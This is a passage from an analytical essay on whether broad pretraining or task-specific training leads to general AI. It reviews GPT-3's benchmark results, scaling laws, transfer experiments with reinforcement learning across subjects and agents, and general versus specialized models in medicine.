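GPT-3 needed far less task-specific practice than BERT-Large, a 2018 model that scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 beat that score with fewer than eight examples per task, or at most a few dozen in total. By Ngo's measure, this was a big step towards the generalization-based end of the spectrum. The comparison of the two kinds of training didn't control for model size, since GPT-3 was about 500 times larger than BERT-Large. Brown and colleagues also did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their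 results don't show how much task-specific practice would have improved it.

GPT-3 did worst on tasks that involved comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, it did no better than guessing, and the researchers couldn't find a wording of the prompt that helped much. It also struggled with ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smaller models all scored about 33%, no better than guessing. GPT-3 did better on the last of the test's three rounds, closing almost half the gap between guessing and the best system.

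Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might explain its failures on WiC and ANLI. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, whereas BERT and many other fine-tuned models use the words on both sides of a gap. If they are right, the failures reflect the limits of this kind of network more than the limits of broad training in general.

The results of another test from 2020 are harder to count as evidence for either route. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including law, medicine and history. GPT-3 got about 44% right with few-shot prompts, compared with 25% for guessing. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer questions, got about 49%.

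UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with more relevant training, therefore beat GPT-3. But that training used other collections of questions, not the MMLU exam, so UnifiedQA was generalizing too. The result is evidence against relying on text prediction alone, and some evidence that training a model to answer questions in one set of subjects helps it in others.

Physics was one of GPT-3's weak subjects. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay written after the first wave of excitement, cites a score of 35% on conceptual physics questions and a score barely better than guessing on college physics.

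### Had GPT-3 seen the answers?

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include the questions it is later tested on. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they set aside test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and scored GPT-3 again on the rest.

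For a quarter of the benchmarks, this method flagged more than half of the questions. Yet the scores on the remaining questions were usually almost the same. In the reading comprehension tests, for instance, the training data contained the passages but not the questions and answers. The clearest problems were with PIQA, where the score was 3 percentage points lower on the unflagged questions, and the Winograd test, where 132 of the 273 questions were in the training data in some form. The researchers marked those results as suspect and dropped several language modelling tests that the training data contained almost in full.

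This check is fairly good at catching memorized answers, but it can't rule out that GPT-3's training data included different questions requiring the same skill, as it must have for translation.

Brown and colleagues therefore invented tasks that the web was less likely to contain. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word with random punctuation marks or spaces between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. In another, it had to restore a word whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", and examples raised its score from 4% to 38%. Since it could hardly do these tasks without examples, it probably learned something about them from the prompt. It also used invented words sensibly after reading a definition. But it could almost never restore a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had, so this kind of learning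 was unreliable even on simple puzzles.

Arithmetic is the most informative case. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 scored:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit arithmetic problems in their test, written in two common ways. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

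GPT-3 solved many sums it had never seen, but it doesn't seem to have learned a general method for addition. A child who has learned to carry can apply the same procedure to longer numbers. GPT-3's accuracy fell too steeply as the numbers grew longer for the extra chances of error to explain it. If it had got each digit right independently 93% of the time, it would have solved about 80% of three-digit sums, as it did, but also about 75% of four-digit sums and 70% of five-digit sums.

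### What did the scaling laws add?

Earlier in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. This error, called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3.

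For computing power, the law has the form

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a* and *b* are positive constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the loss starts at 3. Ten times as much computing power would reduce the loss to about 2.7, and a hundred times as much would reduce it to about 2.4. In terms of perplexity, the model would go from choosing among 20 equally likely tokens to 14, and then to 11. Each further improvement takes another multiplication of the computing budget, but the improvements are predictable.

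Brown and colleagues tested the scaling law with 100 times more computing power than earlier work, and the loss stayed close to the predicted curve. This was important for the generalization-based route because developers could now estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it, and had some reason to think the money wouldn't be wasted.

But the law predicts average performance on text like the training data, not which skills a model will have at a given loss. The loss counts every token equally, and sums are a tiny part of the web, so a model can lower its loss by getting slightly better at common phrases while remaining very bad at arithmetic.

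GPT-3's test scores were only loosely connected to its loss. Trivia scores rose smoothly with model size, but physical reasoning scores rose only slowly, and even the largest model scored at about chance on WiC. In arithmetic, the 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of every other kind of problem, while the next model up solved most three-digit problems. A developer could not have predicted that jump from the formula for loss.

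The jump also makes GPT-3's failure at a task weak evidence that a larger model would fail at it too. In early 2020, someone with access only to the 13-billion-parameter model might have concluded that a model could not learn three-digit addition by predicting text, but a larger model trained on the same kind of text soon did.

### Three readings of GPT-3

People who agreed about the test scores drew very different conclusions about what was holding GPT-3 back.

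The independent writer Gwern Branwen thought the main limit was scale. Branwen's scaling hypothesis, quoted in *How I’m thinking about GPT-N*, is that intelligence comes from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to diverse experience on a scale that nobody could yet reach. If so, researchers would not need to discover a special mechanism for reasoning, because a large enough network trained on varied enough data would develop one. The scaling laws and the jump in arithmetic both fit this view. But the laws covered only text loss, so extending them to general intelligence required another assumption.

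Brown and colleagues expected their own method, scaling up pure text prediction, to eventually hit limits. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, objectives learned from people, and other kinds of data such as images. They also thought that useful assistants might need to take actions towards goals rather than just predict text.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher interested in how the brain works, thought GPT-3 had the wrong architecture, the transformer, which it shares with GPT-2. Byrnes was impressed by the range of human-like concepts GPT-3 had learned, and took this as a sign that text was a rich enough source of experience. But GPT-3 puts each token through 96 layers, and its weights don't change while it writes. Inventing a new gadget might require hundreds of insights that build on one another. People can remember each insight, but GPT-3 would have to work it out again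 from the text every time.

Readers of Byrnes's argument reasonably objected that GPT-3 could sometimes solve a problem it had first got wrong if the prompt led it to write out its reasoning, so the text it wrote could serve as a kind of memory. Byrnes replied that the model might use 30 of its layers just to recover an idea it had written down, leaving too few to develop the idea much further. Byrnes was openly unsure about all this, and in 2023 added a note warning readers not to assume that the argument still reflected Byrnes's views.

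Ngo put more of the blame on the training task. In an exchange with Byrnes, Ngo accepted that GPT-3 had some human-like concepts but doubted that it could reason, and thought it quite plausible that training on language alone would stop yielding improvements before it produced a model that could reason. Ngo compared GPT-3 to Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at chess and Go without being generally intelligent. Similarly, if GPT-3 could do so well at language without being able to reason, optimizing for language might not be enough to produce general intelligence.

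I think Ngo was right to call this evidence significantly weaker than the evidence from board games. Neither Deep Blue nor its designers learned anything about translation from chess, whereas GPT-3 gained at least some skill at dozens of tasks by predicting text. The comparison also depends on GPT-3 being unable to reason, and its performance on arithmetic and word puzzles left that unclear. Rohin Shah broadly agreed with Ngo about why the training task matters, but would not rule out that further scaling would produce reasoning.

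This comment is consistent with Ngo's use of GPT-3 as an early example of the generalization-based route. A model can show that skills transfer from broad training even if its training is too narrow to produce general intelligence. Ngo's example of broader training was the agent in a simulated world, not a larger text predictor.

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* makes the more general criticism that networks like GPT-3 work mainly by interpolation, or filling in gaps between examples they have seen. A network trained on points from the curve *y* = *x*² will fit the curve well within the range of those points but won't continue it beyond them. The essay contrasts this with Galileo's discovery that a pendulum's period depends on its length but not its mass, a rule that applies even to pendulums nobody has built yet. GPT-3's arithmetic looks a lot like interpolation, since it was good at short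 sums and poor at longer ones. But interpolation across most of what people have written could still cover a very large number of useful tasks, including many that nobody had trained the model to do.

The results available in 2020 could not show whether scale, architecture or the training task was the main obstacle, because each would lead to a model that is good at some new tasks and bad at others. To tell which it was, researchers would have to change one factor at a time, for example by training a much larger transformer on the same kind of text, or by giving a model of the same size practice at other tasks.

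### What could one conclude in 2020?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave real but limited support to the claim that broad training can produce general intelligence. Before them, the argument rested mostly on the example of humans. These artificial systems could pick up some simple tasks from a prompt, and they were improving quickly. In the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the score for answering questions about a passage rose from 55 to 81.5 without worked examples, and accuracy on factual questions rose from 4% to 30% with examples. Running a company is still much harder than adding five-digit numbers, and nobody knew whether the same method could produce a system capable of it.

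The results gave much less evidence about whether the generalization-based route would reach superhuman general AI first. Fine-tuned systems were still ahead on most benchmarks, but this didn't clearly favour the task-based route, because the leading ones, such as those built on BERT or Google's T5, had also started with broad pretraining. The benchmarks were therefore comparing models that had a lot of task-specific practice after pretraining with a model that had almost none. None of them came close to testing Ngo's prediction, which was about long, complicated jobs with very little data. They consisted of short questions, often with thousands of training examples available.

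Fine-tuned models with a small fraction of GPT-3's parameters could beat it by wide margins, which showed that task-specific training was still very effective. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 results did not support the claim that the task-based route can never produce general intelligence.

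## Does training on some tasks improve others?

GPT-3's results left open how much training on one thing improves performance on another. Researchers can measure this in controlled experiments by changing what a model trains on, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and testing it on something else. Most of these experiments since 2020 have found some transfer, but the amount varies widely. In some cases, pretraining helped as much as having hundreds of times the available task data would have, while in others, training on one task made a model worse at another.

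### How much task data is pretraining worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer from English to the programming language Python. They trained some models on Python alone and others on English first, then compared how well they predicted new Python code. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. When Python was scarce, this amount followed a simple formula:

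*T* = *k* × *F*^*α* × *N*^*β*

*T* is the amount of Python data that would help the model as much as pretraining does, and *F* is the amount used for fine-tuning, both in characters. *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted constants were *k* = 19,000, *α* = 0.18 and *β* = 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, which is perhaps 10,000 lines of code. Then 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774, so

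*T* ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

Learning English first was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model had. (The measured curves put this case nearer 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough guide to any one model.) With more Python, the same formula gives:

| Python for fine-tuning | Python that pretraining is worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 475 |
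| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

Ten times as much Python raises *T* by a factor of only 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so the ratio falls by a factor of 6.6. This makes sense if English and Python overlap only in part. For example, English text can teach a model the words programmers use in comments and function names. A model trained on plenty of Python can learn those words from the Python itself, so pretraining on English helps it less.

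Pretraining can even hurt performance. When Hernandez and colleagues trained their smallest models on more than 100 million characters of Python, those pretrained on English did worse than those trained only on Python. The researchers called this ossification, meaning that pretraining had left the weights less able to adapt. They did little to tune the pretrained models for this situation, so better settings might have fixed the problem.

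These results fit Ngo's argument well, since broad training helped most where task data was scarce. Pretraining also helped more when its data was similar to the task. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the benefit in the worked example rose to about 546 million characters, nearly four times the benefit from English alone.

However, the experiment covered only one pair of languages and only text prediction. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula to ask how far pretraining could ever replace task data:

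loss = (*A* × *p*^(−*a*) + *G*) × *f*^(−*b*) + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining data, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and *E* is the error that no amount of either can remove. As *p* grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves *G*, the "transfer gap". Enough pretraining can make up for a lack of task data if *G* is close to zero, but only more task data will help if *G* is large. Ngo's prediction about chief executives in effect assumes that the gap for such jobs is small, or that developers can find broad training that makes it small.

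### Can practice at many tasks prepare a model for a new one?

In 2021, two groups tested whether language models could learn to follow instructions for types of task they had not been trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google described the first model, FLAN, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 types of task, such as translation, summarization and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote instructions for each dataset, fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on all but one type, and tested it on the remaining type.

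Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also did much better than the same model without the extra training, which is the more informative comparison. Training on more types of task raised scores on the types left out. Training on the same examples without instructions lowered the average score on those left-out types from about 55% to 37%. So FLAN had probably learned to identify the task from the instruction, and could then use skills it already had from pretraining.

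In one study, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at tasks they hadn't practised. The researchers suspected that the practised tasks used up a small model's capacity. But Sanh, Webson and colleagues found in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unpractised datasets despite being 16 times smaller. T0 had a different design from the models in the first study and was trained on more varied instructions, so size alone doesn't determine whether this kind of practice transfers.

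### What did agents learn in simulated worlds?

Ngo's example of the generalization-based route was an agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world. DeepMind tried something similar in 2021 with XLand, a three-dimensional world in which software generates both the landscape and the games. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The agents could make progress in almost all the new games that DeepMind tried, including hand-designed versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. With 30 minutes of extra training, they also learned some complex games that agents starting from scratch failed to learn at all.

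DeepMind's next agent in XLand, AdA (2023), learned new tasks without changing its weights. It made several attempts at each task and kept a memory of the earlier ones. In some tasks it had to discover a hidden rule, such as which two objects combine to make a third. On 30 hand-designed tasks it had not practised, AdA improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players. Larger networks, longer memories and a bigger pool of practice tasks all helped it adapt.

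AdA therefore met Ngo's standard of learning new tasks with little practice, but only in a world with familiar objects, physics and controls. Nobody showed that it could apply what it had learned to office work.

A system can also have many skills without much transfer among them. Gato, a DeepMind model from 2022, used one set of weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned them by imitating recorded examples and reached at least half an expert's score on more than 450 of them. Because Gato had practised these tasks, its scores are little evidence of generalization. When DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on four new tasks, earlier training helped with some of them, but on the Atari game Boxing, a model trained from scratch outperformed every pretrained version. The researchers suspected that Boxing looked too different from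 the rest of Gato's training data.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the newest agent in this line of work. The agent is built on Gemini, Google's general model, and sees only the screen, like a human player. The team trained it on recordings of people playing seven commercial games and three research environments, then by reinforcement learning in the same worlds. Its success rate was roughly double that of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and close to that of experienced players.

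The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, and it did better than SIMA 1 in both. But SIMA 1 was not built on Gemini, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practising other games and how much from Gemini's pretraining. Ngo imagined skills transferring from a simulated world to real work, but SIMA 2 is better evidence for transfer from text and images to simulated worlds.

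### Does mathematics training help elsewhere?

Since 2025, most experiments on transfer have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematics is the usual choice because it has many problems with known answers, and those answers are easy to verify.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that many were good at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere. The models differed in too many ways to explain why, so the researchers trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same mathematics problems. One version imitated worked solutions from a larger model. The other produced its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows scores in per cent:

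| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

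Both methods taught the model mathematics, but imitation made it much worse at several other tasks, while reinforcement learning left those abilities intact or improved them. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar difference on a smaller scale. When a model was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, its accuracy on school word problems rose from 83% to 88% with reinforcement learning but fell to 82% with imitation alone.

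Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used Huan's mathematics problems again, this time with two models. Reinforcement learning changed their scores as follows:

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
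| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The same practice had opposite effects on the two models in science, planning and tool use. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so the difference could come from that or from its pretraining. Either way, practice in mathematics does not improve planning in every language model.

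Before any mathematics training, the same Qwen model scored 10.7% on the planning test in the first experiment and 54.3% in the second. Much of the apparent 55-point gain in the first experiment was therefore probably due to how the researchers ran the test, for example whether the model's answers before this training were in a form the grader could read. In the second experiment, the model still gained about 12 points.

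### Which subjects transfer to which?

Mathematics and programming may be unusual, because the web is full of both. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics and programming alongside science, logic, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables. They trained Qwen models on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time and tested them on all six.

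Training on almost any subject improved the models' performance in mathematics, programming and science. Performance in the other three subjects improved little unless the models trained on them directly. The researchers suggest that the base models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science during pretraining, so a little practice at anything could bring that knowledge out, but that they had less knowledge of the other subjects to draw on.

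Training on other subjects can transfer very little to logic puzzles. In "zebra puzzles", a solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained on mathematics or on a range of mostly scientific questions scored 1% or less on these puzzles. A model of the same size trained on all six subjects, including zebra puzzles, scored 39%.

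Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and 5,000 examples per subject. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to each test:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
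| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Other puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to improve performance in logic. Transfer between two subjects can therefore be stronger in one direction than in the other.

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. The science test has four answer choices per question, so guessing should score about 25%. The model began at around 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics training raised its score to about 20%, still below chance, and may have taught it little more than to finish its answers properly. The logic result is harder to explain this way, because training on logic brought the model to 98%, while the other kinds of training left it at 33% or lower.

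### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If practising logic can raise a model's mathematics score by 24 points, the model may already have known how to do the mathematics. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

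The number of attempts matters because reinforcement learning can make a model much more useful to someone who wants one answer while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2%. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 128 attempts, its pass@128, is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. If the model always solves the first problem and never solves the second after reinforcement learning, its pass@1 rises to 50% but its pass@128 falls to 50%.

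Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 hard word problems that it rarely got right, they found a sound solution to 24.

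They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, while imitating a stronger model could add new ones. If they are right, transfer comes mainly from pretraining, and practice at one task can't help with another that the base model never gets right. This would not undermine the generalization-based route, but it would limit what developers could add to it with reinforcement learning.

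Several experiments have since found exceptions, mostly on tasks that are rare in pretraining data. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on competition mathematics after 64 attempts, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did. On zebra puzzles, both trained models stayed ahead. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), reinforcement learning in stages brought a model to a 100% success rate on a family of artificial programming problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies.

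*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both one attempt and 256 attempts for three families of models. But its method gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems it can't yet solve. This makes the gains weaker evidence against Yue's conclusion, because Yue already accepted that a model can learn new methods from a teacher.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer the best explanation of the conflicting results, because they controlled all of their models' training data. They generated arithmetic word problems and pretrained small models on those that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

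Practice on the familiar lengths improved pass@1 but not pass@128, just as Yue's group had found. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base models almost never solved. The researchers call the 11-to-14 range the "edge of competence". A model learns nothing new from problems that are too easy and almost never earns a reward on ones that are too hard.

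They also varied the setting of the problems, so the same sum might be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting, but on only a few two-step problems in another. Reinforcement learning then included both settings equally. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models failed to carry their skill over to it. With 1%, they succeeded even on the longest problems. These models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic, so 1% is unlikely to be the threshold for large models. But the result suggests that pretraining has to provide a starting point, though not necessarily a large one.

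Results from October 2026 show the same mixture in ordinary models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem. After mathematics training, it solved fewer problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but more from the 2025 one. The 2024 drop, from 90% to 83%, is a difference of only two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a puzzle it had not practised, its score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The BoxNet result is surprising given Yue's conclusion, although the base model might have solved more of the puzzles with even more attempts.

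I think the evidence now suggests that reinforcement learning often just brings out what a base model can already do, especially in mathematics and programming, but can also teach it to build longer or more difficult solutions from skills it has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for this second effect using theory and experiments. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites other experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is still unclear how far they can learn completely new skills.

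### Does practice at longer work transfer?

Most of these experiments used short problems with a single answer. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 longer programming tasks, such as adding a feature to an existing program. The reward was the share of requirements the model met, or zero if it broke a feature that had worked before.

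The model improved on all six outside tests. For example, its score rose from 31% to 43% on DeepSWE, where the features to build are larger than in the training tasks, and from 67% to 82% on a set of hard command-line tasks. SWE-Marathon gives an agent up to ten hours to build a complete system, which is longer than any task in the model's training. The model completed 5 of its 20 projects, up from 1.

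The researchers compared the model's work before and after training and described what transferred as "a way of finishing work". The original model's failed attempts at DeepSWE typically passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model could program well enough, but it missed a requirement or checked its work poorly. After training, it more often implemented the whole request and tested its work against the instructions.

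Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they had an interest in a good result. They ran each test only once, and all the tests involved computers and code. But they mention an earlier experiment by their group in which the training and test tasks were less alike. They trained a model on office work, with no software engineering, and its score on a test of repairing software rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

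Training an agent on one type of task doesn't always improve its performance on others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that were trained in one simulated environment and then tested in others with different actions and background knowledge. Most improved, but some got worse, and the result depended heavily on the new environment.

### Why would practice at one task help with another?

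One explanation is that different tasks use *shared representations*, the internal patterns a network uses to stand for things such as objects, words or quantities. For example, SIMA 2's gameplay training was entirely in English, yet it could follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin. Its underlying model, Gemini, had presumably learned to represent the same request in similar ways across languages, so once SIMA 2 learned to act on requests in English, it could also act on them in the other languages.

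Shared representations might also explain why imitation did so much damage in Huan's experiment. Huan and colleagues measured how far each kind of training shifted the model's internal activity. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning shifted it by 8.5 units and imitation by 19.2. They argue that reinforcement learning transfers better because it disturbs the existing representations less. However, on tasks that needed little reasoning, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the model trained by imitation scored far worse. Something this measure doesn't capture must explain its lower scores on those tasks.

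A second explanation is that models pick up reusable reasoning habits, such as checking a calculation or trying cases one by one. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, then tested it on very hard mathematics. The share of problems it solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

Software labelled each step of the model's reasoning as one of nine types. Imitating puzzle solutions introduced useful types of step and added 7 points to the mathematics score. Ordinary reinforcement learning then joined those steps into longer chains of calculating and checking, which added another 6 points. The remaining gain came from a version of reinforcement learning that kept the model's reasoning more varied. Imitation transferred in this experiment, unlike in Huan's, so its effect seems to depend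 on what the model imitates and what it could already do.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues developed a mathematical model of how such habits can both help and hurt. It assumes that a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours strategies that earned rewards on similar practice problems, while keeping their relative frequencies the same. In the idealized case, where the model drops every other strategy, its chance of choosing one that suits the new problem becomes

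*P*(rewarded and suitable) / *P*(rewarded),

with both probabilities taken from before training. Suppose a model faces a new problem and uses algebra 30% of the time, systematic search 20% and intuition 50%. Mathematics practice has rewarded algebra and search. If only search works on the new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 20% to 20/50, or 40%. If only intuition works, the chance of success falls from 50% to zero. The same training can therefore improve one task and ruin another, even though the model has learned no new strategy.

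To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers compared 16 answers per question from before mathematics training with 16 from after it. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Those strategies could have been new, or too rare to show up in a small sample.

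The third explanation, *learning in context*, is that broad practice teaches a system how to learn. AdA is the best evidence for this, because it got better at a new task while its weights stayed fixed, so the improvement had to come from its memory of earlier attempts. GPT-3's use of worked examples is more ambiguous evidence. Learning in context is closest to what Ngo had in mind, because a system that can learn a task while doing it doesn't need earlier training on that task.

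### What predicts good transfer?

The best predictor so far of whether a new task will benefit is how much of it appeared in pretraining. Performance on mathematics improves after almost any kind of training, while performance on unfamiliar puzzles mostly doesn't. The base model's success rate on the new task is also a useful guide, because reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that sometimes succeeds. If the model never succeeds and no easier version of the task is available, there are no successes to reward.

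Harder practice problems also aren't always better. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept only the harder mathematics problems, a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 16% to 22%, but its score on a simple programming test fell from 82% to 73%. Training on all six of the study's subjects together worked about as well for each subject as training on it alone, and sometimes better. For agents, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two features of a practice environment that help with unfamiliar environments: how much information it gives the agent about its situation, and how much planning it requires.

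The order of training can also matter. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. With the order reversed, it scored 78% and 25%. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing what to train on next by checking, during training, whether the weight changes from one subject would also help the others. This could be more reliable than guessing from how similar the subjects seem to people.

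Transfer is least likely when the new task was almost absent from pretraining, when the base model never succeeds at it, or when it needs a strategy that practice has discouraged. It is also weak when success depends on qualities that practice never rewarded. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares practice on problems with checkable answers to practice on open-ended requests, where a second model judges each response. Open-ended practice improved mathematics and programming almost as much as direct practice at mathematics. But rewarding only checkable answers soon stopped improving open-ended work, whatever problems the model practised on. This matters for Ngo's argument because a chief executive's work is mostly open-ended, while the tasks with the most practice data tend to be ones a computer can check.

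## Have general models overtaken specialized systems?

General models have mostly overtaken specialized systems in work done with text and symbols. They have beaten systems built for medical exams, financial questions, programming contests and mathematics, usually with some extra help or training in the field. Specialized systems have done better in chess, storm forecasting, driving and predicting protein shapes.

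Most of these comparisons are confounded. The "specialized" system is often a general model with further training, so both systems benefit from broad pretraining. The general model is also usually newer and larger, so it may perform better because of its size. The fairest tests compare a specialized model with the general model it was made from.

### Medicine

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions, and in 2023 it held the records on standard medical question sets. That November Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could match it without medical fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of their nine tests:

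| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| Anatomy | 84.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| Professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 |

With five ordinary examples in its prompt, GPT-4 was behind on seven of the nine tests. With Medprompt, a more elaborate way of prompting, it won eight and tied one. Medprompt works as follows:

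1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for the questions in a test's training set, and software discards any reasoning that reaches a wrong answer.
2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar solved questions and puts them in the prompt.
3. GPT-4 reasons its way to an answer five times, with the answer options in a different order each time.
4. The most common answer wins.

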